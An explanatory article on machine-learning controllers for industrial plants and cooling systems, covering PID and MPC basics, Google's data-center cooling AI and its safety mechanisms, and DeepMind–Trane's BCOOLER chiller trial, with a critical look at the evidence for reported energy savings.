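# Machine-learning controllers in industrial plants, power grids and data-center cooling

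## Industrial control and the place of a learned model in it

Industrial control is the automatic regulation of physical equipment, such as keeping a boiler at pressure, a server hall cool, or a power line within its voltage limits. The computers and devices that do this work are called operational technology. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, defines the term as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Most of this technology runs on feedback formulas and hand-written rules. Since the mid-2010s, some data centers, chemical plants and grid operators have added learned controllers, whose decisions come from a model fitted to data or trained by trial and error. Such a model is usually added to a plant that already has several layers of older control, and the harm a bad output can do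 depends a good deal on which layer the model is in.

### A tank and its layers

In a simple example, a pump fills a three-meter-tall tank through a motor-driven valve, and a downstream process draws the liquid out at an uneven rate. The target level, called the setpoint, is two meters. The valve and a level sensor are at the bottom of the control hierarchy, and no control decisions are made there.

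A PID controller connects them. Many times a minute it subtracts the measured level from the setpoint to get the error e, and moves the valve to the position

u = K₁·e + K₂·∫e dt + K₃·de/dt

The first term opens the valve in proportion to the present shortfall. On its own, it would leave the level slightly off target whenever the draw changed, because the valve would hold its new position only while some error remained. The second term adds up past error and keeps adjusting the valve until the error is gone. The third responds to the rate of change and damps the swings. An engineer tunes the three constants, and the controller uses no model of the tank and no forecast. According to *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025), PID is still the most widely used control algorithm in complex process systems.

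The tank's loop is one of perhaps hundreds that run in the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's ordinary control computers, which also handle the alarms and the operators' screens. A supervisory program above the loops may choose their setpoints. If electricity is cheaper at night, a simple rule could raise the tank's setpoint at midnight so that it fills then. Model-predictive control (MPC) instead uses a model of the tank to predict the level over the next few hours under many possible sequences of setpoint changes. It finds the lowest-cost sequence that keeps the level within limits, applies only the first change, and then plans again from fresh measurements.

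The operator watches all this and can change the setpoint, or take the loop out of automatic and move the valve by hand. If the level reaches 2.4 meters, an alarm alerts the operator but does not act on the process. At 2.6 meters an interlock, which is fixed logic, stops the pump whatever the controller or the operator has commanded. At 2.8 meters a safety instrumented system (SIS), with its own sensor and logic, closes a second valve. Engineers set the required reliability of the SIS from the risk of the accident it guards against. In its technical guidance, HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, makes the main distinction between process control, which works within normal operating limits, and trips, interlocks and emergency shutdown, which detect the onset of a hazard and end it.

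At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, Tank 912 overfilled with gasoline, and a source beyond the depot boundary ignited the vapor cloud. Brazier (2025), in *Buncefield failures aligned to the hierarchy of risk control*, recounts that a faulty level switch kept both an alarm and the automatic pipeline shutdown from working. No learned model was involved, but the accident shows that two layers of protection that look separate on a diagram can depend on the same switch. Anyone who counts on the layers beneath a learned controller to make it safe is assuming that those layers are actually separate.

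Engineers often number the layers of an industrial control system by the Purdue model: field devices at level 0, local controllers at 1, the distributed control system (DCS) and operator screens at 2, site-wide systems at 3, and business networks above that. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies, gives examples of machine learning at each level. Most of them detect anomalies, predict maintenance or advise operators. Using machine learning to control the plant itself is less common and more delicate.

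### Reinforcement learning and its appetite for data

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a decision rule to maximize a reward accumulated over time. The state is what the controller can measure now: in the tank, the level, the rate of draw and the price of electricity. The action is what it can set, here the valve. The reward is a score for each step, which might penalize distance from the setpoint and the cost of pumping. A policy is the rule that turns any state into an action, and training searches for the policy with the largest expected total

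r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, a number no greater than 1, sets how much later rewards count. The sum is what makes the method suit the tank. Filling it tonight costs money now and saves money tomorrow, so a rule that scored only the next step would never do it. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, write the same problem with costs to minimize instead of rewards to maximize.

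The program has to try an action, even a bad one, to learn what reward it brings. In a simulator, this takes only computing time. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes researchers who control the process that generates their data and can draw millions of trial runs from it. A plant produces data much more slowly. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, worked on chiller plants, which make the cold water for a building's air conditioning. They recorded a sample every five minutes, or about 300 a day, so collecting a million samples would take about nine years.

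Each of those samples also has physical consequences. Bloor and colleagues list unsafe operation, off-specification product and infeasible commands among the results of applying an unconstrained RL policy to physical equipment. The only way to record how the tank responds to ten minutes with the valve fully open is to open the valve for ten minutes. If the SIS then trips, production stops.

A developer can train a policy on a simulator and transfer it to the plant if a faithful simulator exists; Luo and colleagues had none for their chillers. Bloor and colleagues find a persistent gap between success in simulation and industrial use, and tentatively attribute it to the number of samples RL needs. The alternative is offline RL, which learns from recorded data without experimenting on the real plant during training. Plants have years of such records, but the records may not contain the right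 information.

### Four degrees of authority

Learned models differ in how much stands between their output and the equipment.

| Degree | What leaves the model | In the tank | What acts on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast | A prediction | Tomorrow's draw on the tank | Another program, which plans the filling |
| Advice | A recommended setting | "Raise the setpoint to 2.3 m" | A person, who may refuse |
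| Setpoints | A target | 2.3 m, written into the loop | A conventional controller such as PID |
| Direct command | A position or speed | Valve 40% open | The valve itself |

Engineers call the advice row advisory mode. The last two rows are closed loop, since no person approves each action. In the dispatch of a power grid (the repeated decision of how much each power plant should generate), a scheduling program can act even on a forecast, which looks like the mildest of the four, without anyone looking at it first.

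A model's errors can have larger effects when it commands a valve directly than when it chooses setpoints for a PID loop. If it chooses a setpoint of 2.3 meters where 2.0 would have been better, the PID loop holds the level at 2.3 meters. If it opens the valve slightly too far, more flows in than the process draws, and the level climbs until the model corrects the error or something else intervenes. Setpoints don't guarantee safety, though, because a PID controller will also drive the level toward a target of 2.9 meters until the interlock trips.

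The best-documented cooling systems fall into different categories in the table. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) describes the neural network behind Google's widely quoted 2016 saving as giving recommendations, so that network belongs under advice. Luo and colleagues sent setpoints and some on/off commands to the chiller plant, and the building's management system could check and alter them on the way. Lazic, Lu and colleagues went further in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), where their program itself set fan speeds and water valves on a Google server floor.

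Some designs do not fit neatly into any row. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, 2026) describes a trained agent that finds parameters for an ordinary PID controller, so far in simulation. Bloor and colleagues describe other agents that retune the PID constants while the loop runs. Such a model does not move the valve directly, but badly chosen constants can make the level oscillate.

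CISA divides systems more coarsely, into passive ones that make recommendations and active ones that directly influence control. It advises owners to limit active control that has no person in the loop and to keep the ability to return to conventional automation or manual operation, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

### When the plant no longer matches the record

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained in and those it is used in. In a plant, most of its causes are ordinary. CISA lists the resulting loss of accuracy as model drift.

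Weather is an obvious example of a condition that can fall outside a model's training data. If a cooling model is trained on data from October to May, its training data includes no July weather, so its predictions for a heat wave are extrapolations.

Equipment changes too. Luo and colleagues describe chillers that lose capacity over months or years as mineral scale, biofilm, dirt and corrosion build up on the heat exchangers. Efficiency jumps as soon as someone cleans the exchangers. The same setpoint can therefore produce a different result from one week to the next, even if the weather and load are the same.

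Sensors also drift. When only one chiller runs, the temperature sensors at its outlet and in the common supply pipe measure the same water, so they should agree. Luo and colleagues plotted one against the other and found that they often disagreed, and that a recalibration had made the readings jump even though the plant itself had not changed.

These problems affect conventional control too. If the tank's sensor reads five centimeters low, a PID controller will hold the level five centimeters too high. It copes with a worn valve, because its integral term keeps opening the valve until the level recovers. A learned policy that maps states directly to valve positions has no such correction unless its designers build one in or retrain it. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day, which helps with slow fouling but less with the sudden change after a cleaning.

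The learned controller can also cause the shift. It is meant to run the plant differently from its predecessor, and doing so takes the plant into states that the old records barely cover.

### Good predictions, bad choices

Suppose the tank's log covers a year in which the PID loop kept the level within two centimeters of its two-meter target. A model trained on this log to predict the level ten minutes ahead can be almost perfectly accurate by always predicting two meters. It would then also predict two meters with the valve closed, so an optimizer that uses it to minimize pumping costs will close the valve.

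A model trained on the log may also make a worse error and get the direction of the valve's effect backwards. The valve was wide open mainly when the process was drawing heavily and the level was falling, so the model may learn to associate open valves with falling levels.

Luo and colleagues encountered the first of these problems. The rule-based controller that had run their chillers was deterministic and kept many settings constant throughout the recorded data. Models trained on this data often predicted from the state alone, without using the actions. Their prediction error was still low, so the usual error measure could not reveal the problem. The team found it by changing one action at a time in the model's input and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected.

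Lazic and colleagues compared two models for controlling the cooling of a server floor. They trained one on three hours of deliberate exploration, in which fans and valves made small random moves within a safe range, and the other on a week of history from the existing PID controllers, 56 times as much data. Each model then controlled the cooling for about a day. Counting only readings close to target, the average cost of fan power and water was 110.2 for the exploration model and 117.9 for the one trained on history, which also strayed from its targets more often. The PID controllers had always kept the air leaving each cooling unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water, so the second model could learn that difference without learning the effects of the fans and valves.

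The evidence for a 7% gap is thin, because the two models ran for only a day each on one floor, and the company that built the system ran the test. The unadjusted averages were nearly equal (115.9 and 116.6), though the paper warns against comparing them because conditions differed. The result is more believable because the exploration model was cheaper in all four combinations of warmer or cooler water and higher or lower server load. A third model did worst, at 140.4. It was trained on three hours of data from a controller that always took the action that looked best at the time and never explored.

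Optimization makes this problem worse because an offline learner looks for the action with the lowest predicted cost, and among untried actions, the lowest prediction may just be the one with the largest error. Conservative Q-learning, one remedy that Bloor and colleagues explain, deliberately raises the predicted cost of actions absent from the log. The drawback is that the controller stays closer to past operating practice, some of which it was supposed to improve on.

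An engineer also cannot easily use the log to test a new policy before switching it on. The basic method weights each recorded outcome by the probability that the new policy would have taken the recorded action, divided by the probability under the old one. If the old controller always did one thing and the new policy always does another, every weight is zero. Bloor and colleagues point out that most industrial controllers are deterministic in this way, and conclude that the method is not ready for robust use in their field. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, finds that research papers often report forecasting accuracy without quantifying the energy saving it enables.

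### Where learned control ends

MPC and RL address the same problem but optimize at different times. MPC solves an optimization at every step while the plant runs. A typical RL policy is optimized during training, so at run time the controller only has to evaluate a function. Bloor and colleagues add that MPC can handle operating limits explicitly inside the optimization, whereas handling them is a major difficulty for RL. They also describe data-driven MPC, which plans with a learned model, as a bridge between the two.

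The system of Lazic and colleagues has features of both model predictive control (MPC) and reinforcement learning (RL). It fits a linear model to data, plans ahead, applies the first step and plans again every 30 seconds. The paper's title uses the term MPC, and its abstract uses RL. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) classifies the system as RL, while *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* classifies it as MPC. Luo and colleagues prefer RL because, they argue, MPC needs a detailed physics model of each building, but the Lazic system does not need one. Their own controller samples 100,000 candidate actions at each step and chooses among them by predicted energy use and predicted violations of the plant's limits, which is closer to planning than the RL label suggests.

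If the test is whether the decisions come from a model fitted to data, the Lazic system is a learned controller and an MPC built on physical equations is not. This test doesn't cleanly separate learned control from ordinary industrial MPC, because engineers have long fitted MPC models to plant trials without calling the result machine learning. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) uses models of processor power and temperature estimated from measurements and calls its controller MPC. That controller used about 28% less cooling energy than a PID baseline under the same workload. Some of that saving presumably comes from planning ahead, which a PID loop cannot do, and the same applies to any learned controller compared only with PID.

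A hand-written rule responds to the same input in the same way until somebody edits it, and an engineer can read it. This should make fixed automation easier to distinguish from a learned model, but CISA classifies some of it as AI that does not learn. Its examples include ladder logic, the relay-style notation in which engineers program much industrial equipment, and a class of safety instrumented systems. By this definition, a plant with no learned model could truthfully report that it uses AI.

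## Google's data centers: from advice to direct control of cooling

Between 2014 and 2018, Google used neural networks that modeled its data-center cooling first for forecasting, then for advice, and later for closed-loop control. Nearly all the evidence about the system comes from Google, mostly from blog posts.

### Predicting the overhead

Data-center operators measure energy overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Google's data centers averaged 1.12 in 2013, meaning that for every 100 units of energy that reached the computers, about 12 more went to cooling, electrical losses and other overhead.

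Kava (2014) writes in *Better data centers through machine learning* that the modeling work began as a side project by Jim Gao, an engineer on Google's data-center team. In *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, the white paper Google released with Kava's post, Gao describes training a network with five hidden layers to predict PUE from 19 inputs, including server load, weather, the number of chillers and cooling towers running, and several setpoints. He had 184,435 samples, taken at five-minute intervals over about two years. On held-out data, the predictions differed from the true PUE by 0.004 on average.

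That error would probably be larger on future data. Gao shuffled the samples before dividing them into training and test sets, so that neither set would lean toward older or newer data. As a result, most test samples had neighbors in the training set from five or ten minutes earlier or later, when the plant was in almost the same state. The test therefore measures how well the network fills gaps in a known record, which is easier than predicting next month. Even on this easier test, the error grew at PUE values above 1.14, where there were few samples.

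Better evidence comes from Gao's test of the predicted effect of an action. The network predicted that raising the temperature setpoint for water leaving the cooling towers would lower PUE by about 0.005. Google then ran a data center for three weeks with the cooling water 3°F warmer. Gao compared the result with a year and a half of operation at the lower temperature, under similar server load and wet-bulb temperature, which depends on the outside air's temperature and humidity. PUE fell by about the predicted amount when only the towers were cooling, but did not fall when the chillers were also running. At this stage the network only supplied predictions, and engineers decided what to do with them.

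### Advice, and the 40% figure

In 2016 Google and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, turned the forecasts into recommendations. According to Google's announcement, an ensemble (several networks trained for the same task) predicted average future PUE. Two more ensembles predicted the data center's temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could check a recommendation against the plant's operating limits before making it. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out.

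Google described a 40% reduction in cooling energy as a best result near the top of its post ("up to 40 percent") and as a typical one further down, where it wrote that the system "consistently" achieved 40%. The evidence in the post is a graph of one day of testing at one live data center, with the recommendations switched on and later off. Switching within a day is a sensible design because the equipment and the season stay the same. However, Google picked the day as typical, and the graph doesn't show how many days it tested or how it allowed for changes in weather and load. Google also reported that the site reached its lowest PUE ever. A record is harder to produce by choosing a convenient baseline, although cold weather could have helped.

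The saving is also a small share of the building's total energy use. Google reported that the 40% cut in cooling energy amounted to a 15% cut in PUE overhead. In a building with a PUE of 1.12, that would lower the PUE to about 1.10 and total energy use by a little under 2%.

The 40% figure was never peer reviewed. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* reports that critics had objected to this and to the lack of reproducibility, but it wrongly cites Lazic and colleagues as the source. Lazic and colleagues, who worked at Google, make no such criticism and cite the earlier work as a demonstration that machine learning can improve PUE. The objection is still fair. Google promised to explain its method in a later publication, but its 2018 post on the successor system contains no data from the 2016 test. The figure is best read as Google's own report of its results at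 one site.

### Why operators asked for direct control

Operators learned some new practices from the recommendations, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). One was to spread the cooling load over more equipment. A fan's power rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so two cooling-tower fans at half speed use about a quarter of the power of one at full speed.

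The operators said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether they could get similar savings without doing it by hand. The system that Google announced in August 2018 makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, and each decision can involve several pieces of equipment. Nobody could review that many carefully. In advisory mode, a person's time limits how often the model can act.

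### One five-minute cycle

Each cycle begins when the data center sends a snapshot from thousands of sensors to Google's cloud. Neural networks there predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature. Gamble and Gao write that the program estimates its confidence in each of billions of possible actions, but they do not explain how it does this in five minutes.

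The program drops actions with low confidence estimates, along with any that break safety constraints written by the data-center operators. From the rest, it picks the action with the lowest predicted energy use and sends it back to the data center. The local control system checks the command against its own constraints and, if it passes, carries it out. Five minutes later the cycle starts again with new measurements. The program can therefore replace a poor choice quickly, but the effects may last longer because a large volume of water takes time to warm or cool.

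Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range than the plant allowed, and accepted smaller savings as a result. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

### The eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms. They explain uncertainty estimation, the two-layer check and the operator's ability to exit AI control. They describe each of the other five in only a phrase, so some of the purposes below are inferred from the names.

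| Mechanism | What it guards against |
| --- | --- |
| Uncertainty estimation | An action that looks good only because the model has little data on it |
| Two-layer verification | A command outside the permitted limits, including one that the cloud software passed by mistake |
| Constant communication between cloud and plant | Decisions based on old data, or commands lost in a broken connection |
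| Continuous monitoring | A plant that crosses a safety limit although each command looked acceptable |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state | Further AI control after a violation, before a person has reacted |
| Smooth transfer during failover | Sudden changes to the equipment at the handover |
| Rules and heuristics as backup | A plant without a working controller after the AI is switched off |
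| Human override | A problem that an operator notices and the software does not |

Some of the eight safety mechanisms depend on others. Uncertainty estimation and two-layer verification can stop a command before it reaches the equipment. Failover and smooth transfer start only if monitoring detects a violation. If monitoring misses one, an operator can still step in, but only after noticing that something is wrong.

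The local check is the most reassuring protection because it runs in the data center with its own constraints and doesn't depend on the cloud software being right. But it may share sensors with the other systems. If one faulty thermometer supplies the neural networks, the local check and the monitoring, all three will rely on the same false temperature, much as the alarm and the shutdown at Buncefield depended on one switch. Gamble and Gao don't say whether any of the protections has separate sensors. They also don't say how many commands were rejected or how often failovers and overrides occurred, so their description of Google's design doesn't show how well the protections worked.

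### From 12% to about 30%

For direct control, Google reported a different measure, kilowatts per ton, which is the electrical power a cooling plant draws for each ton of cooling it delivers. A ton of cooling is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed. A plant that went from 0.60 to 0.42 kilowatts per ton would have improved by 30%.

By this measure the system was 12% better than the historical baseline when autonomous control began, and around 30% better nine months later. Over roughly the same period, the number of training examples rose from about 12 million to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao conclude that such systems improve as they collect data, and this may well explain part of the improvement.

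The published comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the AI, because the baseline is the plant's own past, not the old rules running over the same weeks. Cold weather, a cleaned heat exchanger or a new pump reduces the energy needed for each ton of cooling, whichever controller is running. Dan Fuenffinger, an operator, said he was amazed to see the system learn to use winter conditions to make colder water than usual. His account suggests that the controller found something new, but also that its advantage varied with the season.

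The graph also labels the improvement a trailing twelve-month figure, although autonomous control had been running for less than a year. If the average included months from before the launch, some of the rise came from those months dropping out. Google could have avoided most of these doubts by alternating between the AI and the old rules from day to day, as Luo and colleagues later did in commercial buildings.

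The 30% figure does not show a decline from the 40% figure of 2016, because the two use different measures and different comparisons, and the later one covers several data centers instead of one.

Both figures are old, and later papers that discuss the system have not replaced them. Luo and colleagues cite the 2018 post, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, from March 2026, still quotes the 2016 claim. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)*, a Google white paper from April 2026 by Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, gives grid connections, nuclear plants, solar mapping and fusion as examples of AI at work in the power sector, but not the cooling controller. The omission is weak evidence about whether the controller still runs, because those examples concern other organizations' energy systems, not Google's own buildings.

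The older measure, kilowatts per ton, leaves out water use, so a plant can improve its score by evaporating more water in its cooling towers. The 2018 post has no figures on water use. More recently, on its data-center website, in text that refers to its 2026 environmental report, Google presents cooling decisions as a balance between carbon-free energy and responsibly sourced water.

### Was it reinforcement learning?

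In his 2026 survey, Rawat does not count Google's data-center cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning (RL) unless a public primary source shows that the controller used RL rather than predictive control. Gamble and Gao's 2018 post does not show which method it used, because they never use the term RL and either method could use networks that predict the effects of candidate actions.

The best evidence on the other side is a sentence by Luo and colleagues, whose team included DeepMind and Google staff. They call their core RL algorithm "similar to the one used" in Google's data centers and cite the 2018 post. They name two differences: their agent had to control multiple chillers, and cooling demand changed more often because the number of people in a commercial building varies.

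A predictive controller typically learns how the plant responds from one step to the next and uses that model to plan a sequence of actions. Luo and colleagues' algorithm instead learns the average energy use over a set period after an action, with whatever controller was running at the time making the later decisions. It picks the best-scoring action, then retrains on the results. The 2016 networks predicted the same kind of quantity, average future PUE. If the 2018 system kept that target and retrained on data from its own decisions, it was doing a simple form of RL.

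The system was therefore probably RL as Luo and colleagues use the term. Their paper is public and comes from the organizations that built the system, so it is close to the source Rawat asks for. It falls short because "similar" allows for differences and because the algorithm it documents in detail ran in other buildings. Rawat is not entirely consistent on this point, since the same part of his survey says the work of Luo and colleagues builds on earlier reinforcement learning for Google's data centers.

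### A separate experiment on the server floor

Gamble and Gao's system worked on the plant that supplies the cooling. Lazic and colleagues worked on a server floor, where dozens of air handlers blow air over chilled-water coils and into the aisles between the servers. Each air handler had a fan, a water valve and its own PID controller. Because these controllers acted independently, some air handlers could end up at full capacity while others did little. A supervisory program readjusted the controllers by rule of thumb.

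The team replaced the PID controllers with model-predictive control (MPC) based on a linear model:

x[t] = A₁x[t−1] + … + A₅x[t−5] + B₁u[t−1] + … + B₅u[t−5] + C·d[t−1]

The vector x contains the temperatures and air pressures, u contains the fan speeds and valve openings, and d contains the incoming water temperature and the servers' power draw, which the controller cannot change. Each step lasts 30 seconds, so the model uses the last two and a half minutes of data. The matrices A, B and C would normally have far too many entries to learn from a few hours of data. Lazic and colleagues reduced the number by making each reading depend only on nearby equipment and by reusing the same weights wherever the layout repeated.

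The model started with no information about the floor and predicted that nothing would change. It then learned from the three hours of random exploration. At each step, the program added a small random change to every fan and valve setting, keeping the result within a range that the team had taken from past operation. It also limited the size of each change to protect the hardware.

To control the floor, the program looked for the sequence of settings with the lowest total of

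q·(x − target)² + r·(u − minimum)²

summed over all air handlers and future steps. The first term penalizes temperatures and pressures that miss their targets, and the second penalizes fan power and water use. The limits on fans and valves were absolute, while a temperature away from its target only added to the cost. One of the peer reviewers of Lazic and colleagues picked up on this, and asked whether the team limited only the control steps during exploration or also monitored temperatures at critical points. The exploration limits in the published paper apply to the fans and valves.

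The team compared one day of MPC with a week of PID control, using the same type of temperature target for both. They counted only readings close to target, about 74% of the data in each case, and grouped them by conditions. The costs below are in the units of the program's objective.

| Incoming water | Server load | PID cost | MPC cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20.5°C or below | Up to 70% of maximum | 95.3 | 106.4 |
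| Above 20.5°C | Up to 70% | 107.9 | 104.9 |
| 20.5°C or below | Above 70% | 170.3 | 130.5 |
| Above 20.5°C | Above 70% | 187.8 | 128.7 |
| All | All | 142.2 | 116.7 |

The MPC's advantage came almost entirely from periods of high load. When the water was cool and the load was light, the old controllers were cheaper. They also held their temperature target more closely, though at higher air pressure.

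The overall difference of 17.9% is a reduction in the score that the program was minimizing, which adds up squared fan speeds and valve openings. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites it as a rigorously documented cost reduction at Google's data centers. The monetary saving was 6% when the MPC used the same type of target as the PID controllers, and 9.3% when it directly regulated the temperature in the cold aisles, which is what matters to the servers. Lazic and colleagues write that a precise figure would need longer experiments.

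These savings apply to the cost of cooling the server floor, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 30% that Google reported for its cooling plants. Another reviewer asked for a comparison with DeepMind's system, or at least an explanation of why one was impossible, but the published paper only describes the two as complementary. Its evidence is still easier to judge than the blog posts' because the paper gives the equations and the length of each test, and reports the conditions in which the new controller performed worse. The experiment was too short to show how the controller would perform under drift or rare conditions, and its designers expected that a long-running version might need further random exploration.

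## Two commercial chiller plants: a tested reinforcement-learning controller

Google has published only an outline of the algorithm that controlled its data-center cooling, but Luo and colleagues describe a closely related one, BCOOLER, in detail. DeepMind, Google and Trane ran BCOOLER on the chiller plants of two commercial buildings for about three months each. The team is unusually frank about what went wrong, but each member worked for one of the three companies, and Trane also supplied the conventional controller that BCOOLER was compared with.

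### Two loops of water

A chiller plant has two loops of water, which exchange heat but never mix. In the chilled-water loop, pumps send cold water into the building, where it absorbs heat from the air. A chiller, in effect a very large refrigerator, moves that heat into the condenser-water loop. Pumps then carry the condenser water to outdoor cooling towers, where some of it evaporates and cools the rest. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, explain that evaporation cannot cool the water below the wet-bulb temperature of the outside air, so a tower cools the water less on a humid day.

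Running the tower fans faster takes more power, but it makes the condenser water colder, and a chiller uses less power when it moves heat into colder water. The split of power between chillers and towers that uses the least in total depends on the weather, the building's load and the number of machines running. The most efficient number of chillers also varies. In the logs that Luo and colleagues analyzed, two chillers used more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons of cooling, but less than one at 800 tons.

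Hand-written rules, which engineers call the sequence of operations, normally determine these choices. They switch machines on and off and give each one a setpoint, which a PID loop then holds. BCOOLER took over from the rules and left the PID loops in place.

### Fifty readings and twelve settings

Every five minutes BCOOLER read 50 measurements, which the team had picked from the 176 available, and chose 12 settings. At one of the two sites these were:

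| Setting | Permitted range |
| --- | --- |
| Temperature of the water leaving each of three chillers (three settings) | 40–52°F |
| Chillers running with their compressors on | 0–3 |
| Chillers in "free cooling", with compressors off in cold weather | 0–3 |
| Chilled-water temperature in free cooling | 42–52°F |
| Cooling towers running | 1–3 |
| Cooling-tower water temperature | 40–100°F |
| Condenser-water pumps running | 1–3 |
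| Condenser-water flow | 700–5,400 gallons per minute |
| Chilled-water pumps running | 1–3 |
| Pressure difference in the chilled-water loop | 12.5–20 psi |

The reward for each step was minus the energy that the plant used in those five minutes. A controller with this reward and nothing else would switch the plant off. Everything to do with comfort and safety was therefore in the constraints, 59 on the actions and 24 on the state. In symbols, the problem is to maximize the expected value of

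r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T

subject to x ≤ a ≤ y and c(s) ≤ u

where a is the vector of settings and x and y are its limits. The function c picks out something about the coming states s, such as the highest temperature of the supply water, and u is the limit on it.

The controller can guarantee that it will meet the action constraints, because it can check each command before sending it. It can only predict whether the plant will meet a state constraint, because that also depends on the weather and on how many people come into the building.

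Some of the constraints were complicated. One limit on a temperature t₁ had the form

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)(o₁ − l₂)/(h₂ − l₂))))

Luo and colleagues give this formula as an example of difficulty and do not interpret it. It looks like a limit that varies with o₁. If h₁ is below l₁, the inner part falls in a straight line from l₁ to h₁ as o₁ rises from l₂ to h₂, and is constant outside that range. The formula then adds three degrees of slack and caps the result at h₃. Some of the symbols stood for sensor readings and others for values that the facility manager had chosen and could change.

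The team filtered the controller's actions instead of replacing the state constraints with penalties in the reward. Penalties would have required someone to decide how many kilowatt-hours a degree of overheating is worth, and the team found such numbers very hard to get from the people who ran the buildings.

### How BCOOLER chose an action

The team retrained ten neural networks every day on data up to the most recent day. They had the same architecture but started from different random weights and received the data in different orders. Each took 62 inputs (the 50 readings and candidate values for the 12 settings) and made 25 predictions. One was the plant's average power draw over the next 15 minutes, and the other 24 were the highest or lowest value each constrained reading would reach in that time. A month of operation supplied about 10,000 training examples.

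Luo and colleagues trained their controller on recorded 15-minute outcomes. Many RL methods predict further ahead by adding a network's own estimate of later rewards to the reward of the present step. The team expected this method to be hard to apply to highest and lowest values, and they cite evidence that it is unreliable on data recorded under another controller. They also found a fixed horizon easier to explain to facility managers. However, the score omits any consequence later than 15 minutes.

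BCOOLER had about a minute to reach each decision, in four steps.

1. It generated candidate actions. Even with only four values for each continuous setting, there would be about 10 million combinations. The program applied the action constraints to one setting at a time and dropped the forbidden values before going on to the next, which left about 100,000. Most candidates were close to the current settings and a few were further away.
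2. The ten networks made their predictions for every candidate, and the program took the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the ten answers.
3. The program rejected any candidate for which μ + ασ was beyond the limit on any of the 24 constrained readings. The constant α set how much caution to apply when the networks disagreed.
4. It chose among the survivors. In 95% of decisions it exploited what it had learned, by taking the action with the lowest predicted power plus α standard deviations. In the other 5% it explored, by drawing an action at random with better odds for those with a low predicted power *minus* α standard deviations.

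The last step adds α times the deviation to the predicted power draw when exploiting and subtracts it when exploring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 2, that one action has a predicted draw of 400 kW with a deviation of 10, and that another has 390 kW with a deviation of 30. When exploiting, the program scores them at 420 and 450 and takes the 400 kW action because its score is lower. When exploring, the scores are 380 and 330, so the program is more likely to choose the less certain action. If that action turns out well, the networks' predictions for it will be less uncertain after the next retraining. On a full day of BCOOLER control, 5% of the decisions is about 14 exploratory actions, all of which have already passed the filter.

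The chosen action then went to the building management system for its own safety checks.

### The filter with numbers

The numbers in this example are also invented. The supply water must stay at or below 46°F, and α is 2.

| Action | Mean prediction | Standard deviation | Mean plus two deviations | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 44.8°F | 0.5 | 45.8°F | Passes |
| B | 44.6°F | 0.9 | 46.4°F | Rejected |

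Action B has the lower predicted temperature, but the ten networks' predictions for it vary more, perhaps because the plant has rarely run that way. The filter rejects B because of this uncertainty, even though B would probably have been fine.

How much it gives up depends on α. The live trial used a value of 1, at which A scores 45.3°F, B scores 45.5°F and both pass. If the prediction errors followed a normal distribution with the stated deviation, the water temperature would exceed the mean plus one deviation about 16% of the time, and the mean plus two deviations about 2% of the time. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the deviation measures how much ten networks disagree, and the training does not make that equal to the size of their errors.

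Suppose that the supply-water thermometer reads 1.5°F low. All ten networks learned from that thermometer, so they correctly predict that it will read 44.8°F after action A, and their predictions are as close together as before. Action A still passes at 45.8°F, although the water will reach 46.3°F. Raising α to 3 would reject A, but it would also do so if the thermometer were accurate. The filter guards against gaps in the training data, which make the networks' predictions differ, but it can't detect an error that all ten share. A filter based on a physical model of the plant would also miss the error if it relied on the same thermometer.

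### Testing on alternate days

One site was a university plant that cooled several campus buildings. The other served a building with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At both sites, BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller alternated days, so they ran in similar weather. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller also ran on every day of the week once every two weeks, unless something interrupted the rotation.

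The effects of one controller's choices can last into the next one's turn, so the team discarded data from the first two hours after each handover. They grouped the remaining hours by outside temperature and building load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time spent in it.

Any change in the plant, such as a cleaned heat exchanger, affected both controllers from the next day onward. This makes the test much better than Google's, which compared its data centers with their own past performance.

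Luo and colleagues do not specify whether they averaged percentage savings or amounts of energy. Suppose a plant spends half its time drawing 200 kW and half drawing 800 kW, and a new controller saves 20% at the low level and 5% at the high one. The average of the two percentages is 12.5%, but average power falls from 500 kW to 460 kW, so the plant uses 8% less energy. The difference matters here because BCOOLER's percentage savings were larger at low loads.

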